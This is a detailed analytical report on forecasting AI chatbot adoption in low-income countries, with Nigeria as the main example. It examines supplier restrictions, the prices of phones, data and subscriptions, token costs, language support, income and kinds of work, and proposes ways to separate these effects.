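The best evidence on switching suppliers comes from Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share in 2025, which were 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Iran also had some of the strongest adoption, although Microsoft gave no figure for it. In these countries, American services face restrictions or the government limits foreign technology. DeepSeek's share stayed low in North America and Europe and was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where other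 products already met people's needs.

These shares are consistent with a restriction changing the supplier, but they don't measure how many people use AI. DeepSeek could have half of a very small market in Cuba. The shares also don't show what would have happened without the restriction. There is a hint from China, where Misra and colleagues found that AI use jumped after DeepSeek's success, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, though a probable undercount of phone users may exaggerate the jump. If the finding is right, people waited much longer than the capability lag, because wide use also depends on somebody turning a capable model into a good free product and making it well known.

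Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of other regions, although American chatbots are available in most African countries. It attributes the difference to price and promotion. DeepSeek's chatbot is entirely free, while the better versions of American ones require a paid plan and usually a bank card. Chinese companies, including Huawei, also promoted DeepSeek through partnerships and built it into telecom services. DeepSeek would probably have spread in Africa without any American restrictions, so its share there is a poor measure of their effect.

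Most DeepSeek users in Africa use the company's free website or app, which runs on its servers, rather than running the open-weight model themselves. They still depend on a foreign host and can lose access to it, as they could with other foreign services. The open licence helps developers, who can move the model to another host or to their own machines if DeepSeek stops serving them.

Interruptions and delays like these have a small effect on the forecast for Nigeria. If AI use there grows by three percentage points a year, a 19-day interruption of every service would lower the forecast by less than 0.2 points, and a six-month delay would lower it by about 1.5. Even the permanent loss of all American chatbots would lower Microsoft's figure only until people switched, because the series also counts DeepSeek. The same loss would affect a forecast of ChatGPT users in Nigeria much more, so the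 forecaster should ask about AI use in general unless the client needs to know about a particular supplier.

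## Price

Prices that people can't pay may keep them from using AI for years, while losing a service for a few weeks barely changes a forecast for 2030. Users pay for a phone or computer, data, and sometimes a subscription. Developers also pay for the tokens their software uses. Tokens have become far cheaper since 2022, but phones became more expensive in 2026.

### The price of a phone

An entry-level internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa about 99 percent of a month's income in 2023, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2024 Key Findings* (2024). This figure is widely repeated, and Under Development gives it as if it were current. The GSMA later gave 87 percent for 2024 and, in September 2026, 76 percent for the end of 2025.

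Part of that fall probably reflects revised data. In its 2025 edition, the GSMA cut its 2023 estimate of a phone's cost across all low- and middle-income countries from 17.9 to 16 percent of average monthly income, mainly because the International Monetary Fund had revised its GDP figures. Cutting the 99 percent by the same proportion gives about 88 percent, so phones may have become barely more affordable between 2023 and 2024.

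The GSMA divides the price of the cheapest new phone that can go online, which may be a keypad phone, by an estimate of the poorest fifth's average income. This leaves out second-hand phones, which cost less, but phones also tend to cost more in rural areas than in large cities. Women earn less than men, so across low- and middle-income countries a phone costs 23 percent of a woman's monthly income and 12 percent of a man's.

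Even the 76 percent figure is out of date. The GSMA reports that memory chip prices more than doubled in the two quarters to early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90 percent by the middle of the year. *Memory crisis weighs on Africa's smartphone market* (Davison, 2026) reports that smartphone shipments to Africa fell by 12 percent in the year to the first quarter. The research firm Omdia expects a fall of 26 percent for the whole of 2026 (O'Grady, *Why are smartphone sales declining in Africa?*). A GSMA-led coalition plans to pilot $40 smartphones in six African countries (GSMA, *Pioneering Affordable Access in Africa*), but it wants governments to remove taxes and import duties on them.

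### The price of data

According to ITU (2025), five gigabytes of mobile data a month cost more than 10 percent of average income in nine out of ten low-income countries. For the bottom 40 percent of earners, the cost is about 20 percent. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, find that the same package takes more than 15 percent of the average person's budget in poorer countries, and nearly half of what is left after food.

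Those figures are for a general internet user. Twenty text questions a day use perhaps 50 megabytes a month, a hundredth of the package. People who already buy data for WhatsApp can therefore use a text chatbot for almost nothing extra, but those who would have to buy a package just for the chatbot would pay most of the price that the ITU measures.

### What a month of AI costs

ChatGPT gives unlimited everyday text chats to both free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* Go allows more images, file uploads and data analysis, but doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that series. Someone who only types questions therefore gains little by paying for Go.

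ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month in the United States, and Plus, the next plan up, costs $20 (Gulf News, *OpenAI’s cheaper ChatGPT Go plan goes global after India debut*). Go launched in Africa at about $5 (HapaKenya, *OpenAI launches affordable ChatGPT Go plan in Africa*, 2025), and the price in Nigeria was ₦7,000, or $4.71 (TechCabal, *OpenAI brings ChatGPT’s cheapest plan to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa*). Plus adds features including the coding agent Codex (Neowin, *ChatGPT Go goes global*). Heavier users can buy a Pro plan at $100, $200 or $500 (OpenAI, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*).

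The table below applies these prices to a country with an average income of $75 a month, which is low-income by the World Bank's definition, and to one with $150. The second figure is typical of sub-Saharan Africa, since TelecomLead reports that a $39 smartphone costs 26 percent of average monthly income there. The calculation assumes that:

- the phone costs $39 and lasts two years
- a programmer's laptop costs $300 and lasts four years
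- data costs $1.50 a gigabyte, which is what five gigabytes at 10 percent of a $75 income implies
- the free user needs 50 megabytes a month, the Go subscriber 500 and the programmer 2 gigabytes.

| Use | Device | Data | Plan | Total | Share of $75 | Share of $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | $1.63 | $0.08 | $0 | $1.70 | 2% | 1% |
| Cheapest paid plan (Go) | $1.63 | $0.75 | $5 | $7.38 | 10% | 5% |
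| Coding agent, light use (Plus) | $6.25 | $3 | $20 | $29.25 | 39% | 20% |
| Coding agent, heavy use (Pro at $100) | $6.25 | $3 | $100 | $109.25 | 146% | 73% |

The free chatbot looks cheap because the table spreads the phone's $39 price over 24 months. Buyers have to pay that all at once, and it is 52 percent of a month's income in the poorer country. A free user who bought the full five gigabytes of data instead of 50 megabytes would spend 12 percent of income rather than 2 percent.

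Average incomes overstate what the poorest people can afford. The GSMA's figures for 2024 imply that the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa earn about 30 percent of the average, which would be $22.50 a month in the poorer country. Free use would take about 8 percent of that income, and Go would take about a third.

### Do free and cheap plans bring in more users?

India is the best place to look for the effect of price, because several companies gave away paid plans there at about the same time. OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go from 4 November 2025, Google gave its AI Pro plan to customers of the mobile operator Jio, and Perplexity gave its Pro plan to customers of the operator Airtel. *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (The Star, December 2025) cites estimates from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower. They put ChatGPT at 73 million daily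 users in India, up 607 percent in a year, and Gemini at 17 million, up 15 percent since the Jio offer began in November.

The 607 percent growth is weak evidence about free plans, since the free year had been running for only about five weeks of the twelve months. Gemini's 15 percent rise covers the right period but has no comparison group. ChatGPT's sevenfold growth over the year averages about 25 percent every six weeks, so a rise of 15 percent in about that time is not obviously faster than growth without a giveaway. The giveaway's effect could be anywhere from zero to a couple of million daily users.

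Better evidence may come as the free offers end. Jio stopped giving Google AI Pro to new users in November 2026 (Chouhan, 2026, *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*). Free Go accounts renew at ₹399 a month, less than $5, unless the customer cancels (Business Today, 2026, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*). OpenAI seems to expect many cancellations. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in August that some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 each. If daily use in India barely drops over the winter, the offers mostly went to people who would have used the free version anyway.

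Google gave university students in several African countries, including Nigeria, a free year of AI Pro from late 2025. Students are among the people most likely to use a chatbot already, so such offers probably raise usage per user more than the adoption rate.

In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI reports that adoption grew fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries. It mentions its free and Go plans alongside that result but does not measure how much they contributed. Forecasters therefore have no reliable published estimate of how AI use responds to price.

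Free plans also have to cover their costs eventually. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to show ads to Free and Go users in India. Advertisers usually pay less to reach poorer people, so ads may not cover the cost of free chat as easily in a low-income country as in a rich one.

### Paying without a bank card

Some people could afford $5 but have no way to send it. According to OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing*, its website accepts credit and debit cards in every country and local payment systems in India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Korea, but the page lists no African mobile money service. Nearly every household in Kenya has used one such service, M-Pesa, and HapaKenya calls Kenya the world's leading country for ChatGPT adoption. OpenAI also doesn't bill in Kenyan shillings, though it does bill in naira and Tanzanian shillings.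 Subscribing through a phone's app store may help where the store accepts mobile money.

Developers face a stricter version of the same barrier because OpenAI sells API credits only in US dollars. A developer in Malawi needs a card that works abroad and bears the risk that the local currency falls against the dollar. Local resellers can remove both problems. *Kenya's Fikra API brings AI inference to African developers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a Kenyan service that lets developers use AI models and pay with M-Pesa.

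Prepaid airtime solved a similar problem for phones by letting people pay in cash and in small amounts. Free chat goes further, because it costs nothing beyond the data. Paid plans, which bill a card automatically each month, are closer to the old landline contract. Five dollars a month is about 17 cents a day. Daily access at that price, bought with airtime, would suit people with irregular incomes much better than a subscription. The arrival of such a product could be a reason to forecast faster growth in paid use.

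### Cheaper tokens, bigger bills

The price of matching the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, or roughly 17-fold a year. Epoch AI made a broader estimate in March 2025. For several benchmarks, it tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed score. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines began after January 2024, so they may not last. Cheap models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in everyday use, so the price of useful work has probably fallen more slowly.

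These declines matter a great deal for simple services. A ministry's text line that answers 20 questions a month from each of a million farmers, at 500 tokens per exchange, would use 10 billion tokens a month. Those tokens would have cost $200,000 at the 2022 price and $700 at the later one. If each text message costs one cent, sending the 40 million questions and answers costs $400,000 a month, so tokens have become a trivial part of the budget.

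Users at the frontier have a different experience, because their spending depends on three things:

spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Agents use far more tokens per request than chat does. The coding agent that Nguyen and colleagues tested sent 24 prompts for one request, and an agent typically resends its instructions, the relevant files and its earlier steps each time. If each prompt averages 30,000 tokens, the task takes 720,000 tokens, 1,440 times as many as a chat exchange. Even if tokens become ten times cheaper, a user who moves from chat to agents pays 144 times as much per request. At an illustrative frontier price of $5 per million tokens, the task costs $3.60, and three tasks each working day cost nearly $240 a month. Providers usually discount repeated text, which would lower the bill, but some languages need more tokens for the same sentence, which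 would raise it.

The subscription market shows both trends. In June 2026 Google cut its budget plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month (Whitehead, 2026, *Google Slashes AI Plus Subscription As AI Price War Reaches US Consumers*). OpenAI added its $500 plan and gave new $200 subscribers a smaller allowance than before, a change it attributes to more efficient models. Agents are also becoming available on less expensive plans. In December OpenAI opened its personal agent, Dots, to Plus subscribers (Whitehead, 2026, *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*). But at $20, a month of Plus still costs more than a quarter of a month's income in the poorer country.

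### Which price to put in the forecast

The forecaster should look for the price that actually stops people, since a fall in any other price will change little.

| Use | Price most likely to stop people | Where it is heading |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot, no phone yet | The handset, paid at once | Up in 2026 |
| Free chatbot, already online | None, apart from data | Slowly down |
| Paid plan | The subscription and the means to pay it | Down a little |
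| Coding agent | The subscription or tokens, then the laptop | Down for today's abilities, flat or up for the newest |
| Text or voice service for the public | Messages and calls, paid by the provider | Depends on local operators |

A one-off price such as a handset's can go into the forecast through the ceiling. If incomes follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve once plotted on a logarithmic scale), then

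share who can afford it = Φ(ln(*aM*/*c*) / *σ*)

Here *c* is the price, *M* is the median monthly income, *a* is the share of a month's income that people will spend, and *σ* measures inequality. Φ converts the result into a share of the population. The GSMA considers phones affordable at 15 to 20 percent of average monthly income. With *a* at 20 percent, an average income of $150 and *σ* at 0.8, *M* is about $109 and the results are:

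| Price of the phone | Share who can afford it |
|---|---|
| $50 | 15% |
| $39 | 23% |
| $30 | 34% |
| $20 | 54% |

The 23 percent figure is close to the 24 percent of Africans who owned a smartphone in 2024, but the match is partly luck, because setting *a* at 15 percent would give 14 percent. The change from row to row is more useful than any single figure. Raising the price of a new phone from $39 to $50 cuts the number of people who can buy one by more than a third.

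Many published projections already include an assumption about prices. Tech Africa News reports a forecast that smartphone adoption in sub-Saharan Africa will rise from 54 percent in 2024 to 81 percent by 2030 (probably as a share of connections), and notes that the rise depends almost entirely on cheaper devices. A forecaster who starts from the 81 percent figure and then adjusts it upward for falling prices would count their effect twice. In 2026 the adjustment should be downward instead.

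A forecast of subscription or token prices has to specify whether it covers a fixed ability or the current frontier. Suppose programmers in the poorer country will pay 5 percent of average income, or $3.75 a month, for what the $20 plan does today. The price has to fall 5.3-fold, which takes about nine months if it falls tenfold a year and 18 months if it falls threefold a year. The slower rate is the safer assumption for subscriptions, because companies set those prices partly by what customers will pay. A forecast about the newest agents should assume the price stays at $20 a month or more.

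Price has a modest effect on the forecast for Nigeria. Most Nigerian internet users who do not use AI could already do so for free, so cheaper tokens would add few users. If expensive phones halved the growth of internet use for two years, about 51 percent of Nigerians would be online in 2030 instead of 53, and AI use would be half a percentage point lower if the same share of internet users used AI. Losing free chatbots would reduce AI use more, but the forecast already includes that risk in its one-in-ten chance of a stall.

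## Language, income and kinds of work

About three in four Nigerian internet users do not use AI, although most of them could for free. Researchers have three main explanations. Chatbots may work badly in people's languages, people may be too poor to get much out of them, or their jobs may involve few tasks a chatbot can help with. All three apply in most low-infrastructure countries, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters.

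### How much language holds back adoption

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) sorts languages into three groups, mainly by how much text each has in a web collection covering more than 1,000 languages. English, French and Japanese are high-resource; Korean, Thai and Hindi are mid-resource; and most others, such as Malawi's Chichewa, are low-resource. It then assigns each country to the group of its dominant language.

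In 2025, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI in the countries where a low-resource language dominates, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere. The first group is also much poorer, so this gap says little about language. The researchers tried to remove the effect of poverty in four steps:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to be in the low-resource group, given its income, electricity access, internet access and age structure.
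2. They gave the other countries more weight the higher that likelihood was, so that Angola, which is poor but mainly Portuguese-speaking, counts for far more than Germany.
3. They fitted a curve relating AI use to the language group and the same four factors.
4. They used the curve to estimate how many people in the low-resource group would use AI if their countries were not in it.

Without the language barrier, the curve predicts usage of 12.1 percent, compared with the actual 10.0 percent. The figure of about 20 percent that other researchers quote comes from this gap of 2.1 points, which equals 21 percent of the current number of users or 17 percent of the predicted number. The gap is also less than a fifth of the raw gap of 11.4 points.

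The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the three alternative methods gave intervals that just include zero. The intervals are wide partly because few poor countries have a dominant high- or mid-resource language. After weighting, the comparison group carried only as much information as 21 equally weighted countries. The gap was 1.2 points in 2024, but the data are too noisy to show whether it grew.

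The country labels are also rough. Benin and Chad count as high-resource, presumably because of French, but Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire count as low-resource although French is widely used in both. Eswatini is high-resource and Botswana low-resource, although English is an official language of each. Random mistakes like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is, and Misra and colleagues found similar or larger gaps when they labelled countries in other ways. Microsoft's regional averages for poor countries probably hide some of the effect too, because they give neighbours the same figure whatever their languages. The true effect could therefore be larger than 2 points, but it could also be smaller, because the four controls leave out schooling and kinds of work.

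### Which languages AI works in

Developers have concentrated on a few languages. Occhini and colleagues counted the models for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language has the same number of models and close to 1 when one language has them all, was 0.91. It rose to 0.97 when they counted only models built for a single language.

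The number of speakers explains only about 30 percent of the variation in how many models a language has. On average, a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models. Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, has as many models as Breton, with about 200,000. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models. The number of models falls fastest beyond about the 116th language in the ranking, where most languages have no support from a government or school system. From there on, a language ten times further down the ranking has about one forty-ninth as many models.

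These counts measure effort, but a published model may work badly. They also leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, any of which might handle Igbo well even if Hugging Face had no good Igbo model. The concentration therefore matters more for a university that wants to run an open-weight model than for someone using a chatbot on a phone.

Test scores are a better guide to how well chatbots work in different languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) reports scores for 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a translated version of the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. The models averaged 64.6 percent in 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 percent in 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 percent in five African languages. These averages include weaker models and no recent ones, so today's best chatbots probably do better. A more widely quoted test, MMMLU,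 covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but developers usually publish a single average, so good scores in French and Spanish can hide a poor one in Yoruba.

Daepp and Slaughter also studied which languages people used, sampling 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. People used almost every language with an average test score below about 65 less than a hundredth as often as English. Above 65, use rose with the score. African languages were almost entirely absent from the sample.

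This could mean that people only start using a chatbot in their language once it handles that language well enough. But languages with plenty of text online tend to have both better scores and more speakers with internet access, so some of the pattern would appear even if quality had no effect on use.

In Africa and Asia, the share of Copilot users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who know English. Some of these users may have switched to English because the chatbot worked better in it, while others may belong to the educated minority who come online first. The conversations cannot show which, because people who gave up or never tried are not among the regular users. Either way, current figures largely omit the people most affected by poor language support, who make up much of the population that a forecast for 2030 has to consider.

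### Why some scripts cost more

Language also affects how much computing a conversation takes, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Most systems for splitting text into tokens start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a letter in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, three. The system then learns to merge the sequences that appear most often in a large body of text. Common English words become single tokens, but Amharic words are rare in that text, so they stay in pieces. In the worst case, a five-letter Amharic word takes 15 tokens. Developers can reduce this difference by training the system on more languages, so it varies between models.

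If a language needs four times as many tokens as English, the ministry's text line for a million farmers would cost $2,800 a month in tokens instead of $700, which is still trivial beside the $400,000 it pays for text messages. The difference would matter more to a university running its own model. At 30 tokens a second, an answer that takes 10 seconds in English would take 40, and the same memory would hold a conversation only a quarter as long. An agent that works through long documents in the language would cost up to four times as much.

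The script can also raise the cost of text messages. A standard message holds 160 characters, but only 70 if it includes a character outside a basic set that covers English and a few other European languages. Hausa's hooked letters and Yoruba's dotted ones are outside the set, so a 160-character answer containing even one of them takes three messages instead of one. If every answer did, the ministry's bill would double to $800,000. Developers can avoid this by using plain letters, but some Yoruba words would then be hard to tell apart.

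### What happened when models learned Korean

AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan rose sharply after models improved in local languages, which makes these countries a partial natural experiment. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 16 out of 100 on a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. On Japanese professional exams, the best models' scores rose from about 51 percent to over 90 percent.

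The next table compares these countries with others in Microsoft's series. The language groups are those of Misra and colleagues.

| Country | Language group | AI users, early 2026 | Growth since first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Mid-resource | 37.1% | 43% |
| Thailand | Mid-resource | 12.4% | 36% |
| Japan | High-resource | 22.5% | 34% |
| United States | High-resource | 31.3% | 19% |
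| Poland | Mid-resource | 31.0% | 17% |
| Hungary | Mid-resource | 32.2% | 15% |
| World | | 17.8% | 18% |

In the second quarter of 2026, AI use again grew faster in all three countries than the 6 percent worldwide. It grew by 9 percent in South Korea and 8 percent in Thailand, according to RYT9, and by 10 percent in Japan, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Microsoft concludes that use is likely to grow as models improve in other languages. But much else changed in these countries. In South Korea, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli went viral in April 2025, shortly after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator. The generator required no technical skill, and Microsoft believes many people who came for it stayed. South Korea's parliament had already passed an AI law in December 2024, and the government reorganised its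 national AI committee in September 2025. Japan also introduced new national policies. People in all three countries already had good phones and connections.

The evidence for Thailand is even weaker, because Microsoft gives no test scores for Thai and MMMLU does not include it. Polish and Hungarian are also mid-resource languages, yet growth in Poland and Hungary was ordinary. This may be because models were already better in European languages and had less room to improve, but nobody can check this without scores for each language over time.

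A simple calculation gives a rough upper limit on the language effect. If AI use in South Korea had grown at the American rate, 30.8 percent of its working-age people would have used AI in early 2026. The actual share was a fifth higher. By the same method, Thailand had about 15 percent more users than expected and Japan 13 percent more. AI models' better language skills, viral pictures and government policy together account for these gains, so language alone probably added less, unless something else was holding the three countries back.

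The results may not carry over to low-infrastructure countries. Developers had plenty of Korean and Japanese text to train on, but Misra and colleagues argue that low-resource languages will stay behind until someone builds good datasets for them. Over the same period, AI use grew by only 11 percent in Kenya and 16 percent in Nigeria, although developers test their models in Swahili and Yoruba.

### Income

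Income and AI use are strongly linked across countries. Anthropic (2026) found that 1 percent more GDP per person goes with about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person, an elasticity of about 0.7. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person has about five times the use per person.

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, split Anthropic's 114 countries into three equal groups by income and estimated the elasticity in each:

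| Group | Countries | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 38 | 0.76 |
| Middle income | 38 | 0.44 |
| High income | 38 | 0.63 |
| All | 114 | 0.69 |

Strauss concludes that income does not explain adoption well in middle-income countries, and that these countries can speed up adoption through education, infrastructure and language access without waiting to grow richer. That advice may be right, but in the data income is still linked to adoption in these countries, though more weakly. Estimates within a narrow band of incomes are also less certain, since other differences matter more when incomes are similar.

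Strauss's claim that middle-income countries use AI "beyond what wealth predicts" does not follow from the lower elasticity either. The elasticity measures how much use rises with income within the group, not whether the group as a whole uses more or less AI than its income suggests.

The dispute matters little for the poorest countries, where Strauss's estimate is slightly higher than Anthropic's. The "middle-income" group ranges from South Africa to Poland, while India and Indonesia fall in the low-income group.

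Forecasters can also misuse an elasticity by treating it as a growth rate. If Nigeria's income per person grew by 2 percent a year for four years, an elasticity of 0.76 would predict about 6 percent more Claude use. AI use in the Global South rose by 24 percent in little over a year, far faster than incomes, so most growth comes from the spread of the technology itself. Income is useful for predicting a country's AI use relative to other countries, but of very little use for predicting how fast AI use will grow across all of them.

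Anthropic found that US states with 1 percent more income per person use Claude 1.8 percent more, but income explains less of the variation between states than between countries. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in use between states. Americans mostly share a language, an electricity standard and access to the same services, so comparing states avoids several differences that complicate comparisons between countries. The state results suggest that kinds of work matter in their own right, at least in a rich country.

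### Kinds of work

An accountant has more use for a chatbot during the working day than a subsistence farmer does. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, turned this idea into a number for each of 141 countries. They started from an index of occupational exposure, the extent to which AI could speed up or take over the tasks in a job, which researchers at the International Labour Organization had built from workers' and experts' judgements. They then averaged it over the workforce:

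national exposure = Σ (share of workers in occupation *j* × exposure of occupation *j*)

Luxembourg, which has a large finance industry, scores 0.37, and Burundi scores 0.14. Office and knowledge work employs 61 percent of workers in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique, where 73 percent work in agriculture.

Some scores look doubtful. Somalia scores 0.26, higher than Thailand and Vietnam, and Niger scores higher than India. National labour surveys differ in quality and in whom they count as employed, and they are probably least reliable in the poorest countries. Nigeria has no score.

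Exposure alone accounts for 77 percent of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81 percent of the variation in OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use, and 61 percent of the variation in Microsoft's estimates. These shares (R²) measure how well a line fits the countries used to draw it, so they don't test it on new data. A difference of 0.10 in exposure goes with about 12 times as much Claude use per person and 20 more points on Microsoft's measure.

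Those figures look like strong evidence that jobs drive adoption until income enters the comparison. This table gives the R² for each combination of factors:

| Factors used | Claude use | ChatGPT ranking | Microsoft's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Share of white-collar workers alone | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Income alone | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| White-collar share and income | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
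| All three | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Number of countries | 114 | 88 | 106 |

Once the forecaster knows a country's income and the share of its people who do white-collar work, the detailed exposure score adds nothing. Income alone does better than exposure on two of the three measures, which helps forecasters because income figures exist for almost every country. The kinds of jobs people do are still useful for prediction, since the white-collar share improves the fit even when income is included.

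Murugan and colleagues' results also show how much an elasticity depends on definitions. Their figures imply that 1 percent more income goes with about 1.1 percent more Claude use, compared with 0.7 percent in Anthropic's analysis. Most of the difference is probably because they adjusted incomes for local prices, which makes poor countries look less poor. A forecaster who uses a published elasticity therefore has to measure income the same way the study did.

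The mix of jobs may also matter less in the poorest countries because many of the early users are students. Daepp and Slaughter found that schoolwork made up a larger share of Copilot conversations in poorer countries and leisure a smaller one. Anthropic found the same for Claude. The results differ on paid work, which is somewhat more common in poorer countries on Copilot and in richer countries on Claude. One possible reason is that people in rich countries who use AI heavily for work have moved from the free Copilot to a paid product. A farming country with many secondary-school and university students could therefore adopt chatbots faster than its job mix suggests, although some students may stop using them when they graduate into jobs where AI is of little use.

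### Why these factors are hard to separate

Burundi has the lowest exposure score of the 141 countries. Only 3 percent of its workers have white-collar jobs, a low-resource language dominates, few people are online and incomes are among the lowest in the world. Its AI use is low, but we can't tell from Burundi alone which of these factors is responsible. Most poor countries share these traits and most rich countries have the opposite ones, so a regression can separate their effects only by using exceptions, such as a poor country with a widely used world language or a rich one with few office workers.

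The loss of information can be calculated. If the other factors already predict a share *R*² of the variation in one factor, the uncertainty (variance) of that factor's estimated effect is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *R*²)

Income and white-collar share together predict 93 percent of the variation in exposure, which multiplies the variance of exposure's estimated effect by about 14. Microsoft's 106 countries therefore provide about as much information about exposure's own effect as seven or eight countries would if exposure varied independently of the other two. The estimated effect of exposure on Microsoft's measure falls from 204 (standard error 17) to −12 (standard error 51) when income and white-collar share are included.

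A forecaster who adds up separate estimates for exposure, income, language and internet access will count the same gap several times. In early 2026, 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 8.7 percent of Kenyans. Kenya's lower exposure score alone predicts a gap of about 25 points, more than the actual 22.6. Income per person in Kenya is roughly a thirteenth of the American level after adjusting for prices, and that difference alone predicts a gap of about 20 points. Subtracting both from the American figure gives Kenya an adoption rate of −14 percent, before accounting for language or internet access.

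Adding controls does not fully solve the problem, because the estimated effect of each factor depends on which others are included. Misra and colleagues controlled for income and the internet but not for jobs or schooling. Murugan and colleagues' adoption regressions control for income and white-collar share but not for language. If countries with low-resource languages also have fewer office workers at the same income, the 2.1-point language effect includes some of the effect of jobs. Murugan and colleagues' estimate for white-collar share may likewise include some of the effect of language.

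Controlling for too much causes a different error. Richer people use more AI partly because they can afford an internet connection, so a regression that holds internet access fixed understates the importance of income. Regressions also attribute some of the effect of badly measured factors to well-measured ones. Countries report GDP every year, but nobody has reliable figures for how many Nigerians read English comfortably, so some of the effect of language probably appears under income.

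Fan and Nguyen ran into the same difficulty in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper. They estimated the value of the time that AI saves in each country as a share of GDP. Income strongly predicted this share on its own, but the effect vanished once they added other factors, and an index of how ready a country is to regulate AI became the strongest predictor. They left out the rest of the readiness index because its parts were "too collinear with income to enter separately". Countries with capable regulators usually have capable schools, companies and power grids too, so the result doesn't show that a poor country could raise its use of AI much by passing an AI law.

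Fan and Nguyen's finding on English is more useful, although the effect is small. They measured how concentrated AI's time savings are in high-paid occupations, on a scale where 1 means all the savings go to the highest-paid. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Where English is an official language, the score fell by about 0.005 more per quarter than elsewhere. At that pace, English alone would take more than 20 years to close the gap between Tanzania and the United States. The data cover only two three-month periods, and in many of the poorest countries all the recorded conversations fell into one occupational group, so those countries' scores could not change.

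A regression across some 140 countries can roughly predict AI use in a country without data, put a rough upper limit on a factor's effect, and pick out countries that use much more or less AI than similar ones. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, has a lower exposure score than the United States but more than twice the share of AI users, which suggests that policy or demography matters a great deal there. The regression cannot predict how AI use in northern Nigeria would change if chatbots became fluent in Hausa, because no country in the data has changed its language while everything else stayed the same.

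### Data that would separate them

Comparing people within a country would give better evidence, because they share the same government, phone companies and data prices. Chatbot companies already have some of this evidence.

| Data | What it would show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly use by region and language, before and after a model improves in one language | The effect of language, with neighbouring regions as a comparison | AI companies |
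| Household surveys that record language, income, schooling, job, phone and AI use for each person | Which factor matters among people who share a country | Statistical offices, if they add the questions |
| Use by speakers of one language on both sides of a border, such as Hausa in Nigeria and Niger | The effect of income, infrastructure and policy with language held fixed | AI companies or surveys |
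| A trial that gives randomly chosen people a better local-language assistant or free data | Cause and effect for language or price | Ministries, charities or AI companies |

Daepp and Slaughter suggest the first of these, treating the release of improved models as a natural experiment. It would work best if a model improved greatly in Hausa but not in Yoruba, and if the company published separate usage figures for Kano, where most people speak Hausa, and Ibadan, where most speak Yoruba.

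Trials give the clearest answer but have to be fairly large. A trial needs roughly 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent, which is about the size of the estimated language effect. A ministry about to spend millions on a farm advice line could afford this by offering the service in the local language in some districts and in English in others for the first few months.

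Until such data exist, a forecast should make a single adjustment for language, income and kinds of work. Nigeria's current 10.1 percent AI use already reflects all three, so the forecaster only has to estimate how much they will change by 2030. Income growth of 2 percent a year would add about 0.6 points, based on the link between income and Microsoft's estimates of AI use. If language lowers AI use in Nigeria by the average amount and models remove that effect entirely, use would rise to about 12.2 percent, with an uncertainty range of 10.5 to 13.9 percent. The mix of jobs changes too slowly to matter much in four years.

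Language may still matter more for Nigeria's later users than these estimates would imply, because they come from a period when most African users were probably comfortable in English. Many of those still offline are not. If chatbots remain poor at Hausa, adoption could grow normally for several years and then level off sooner than a curve fitted to the early figures would predict. Good voice services in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin would be a reason to raise the forecast's ceiling on adoption, though they would add little to next year's figure.

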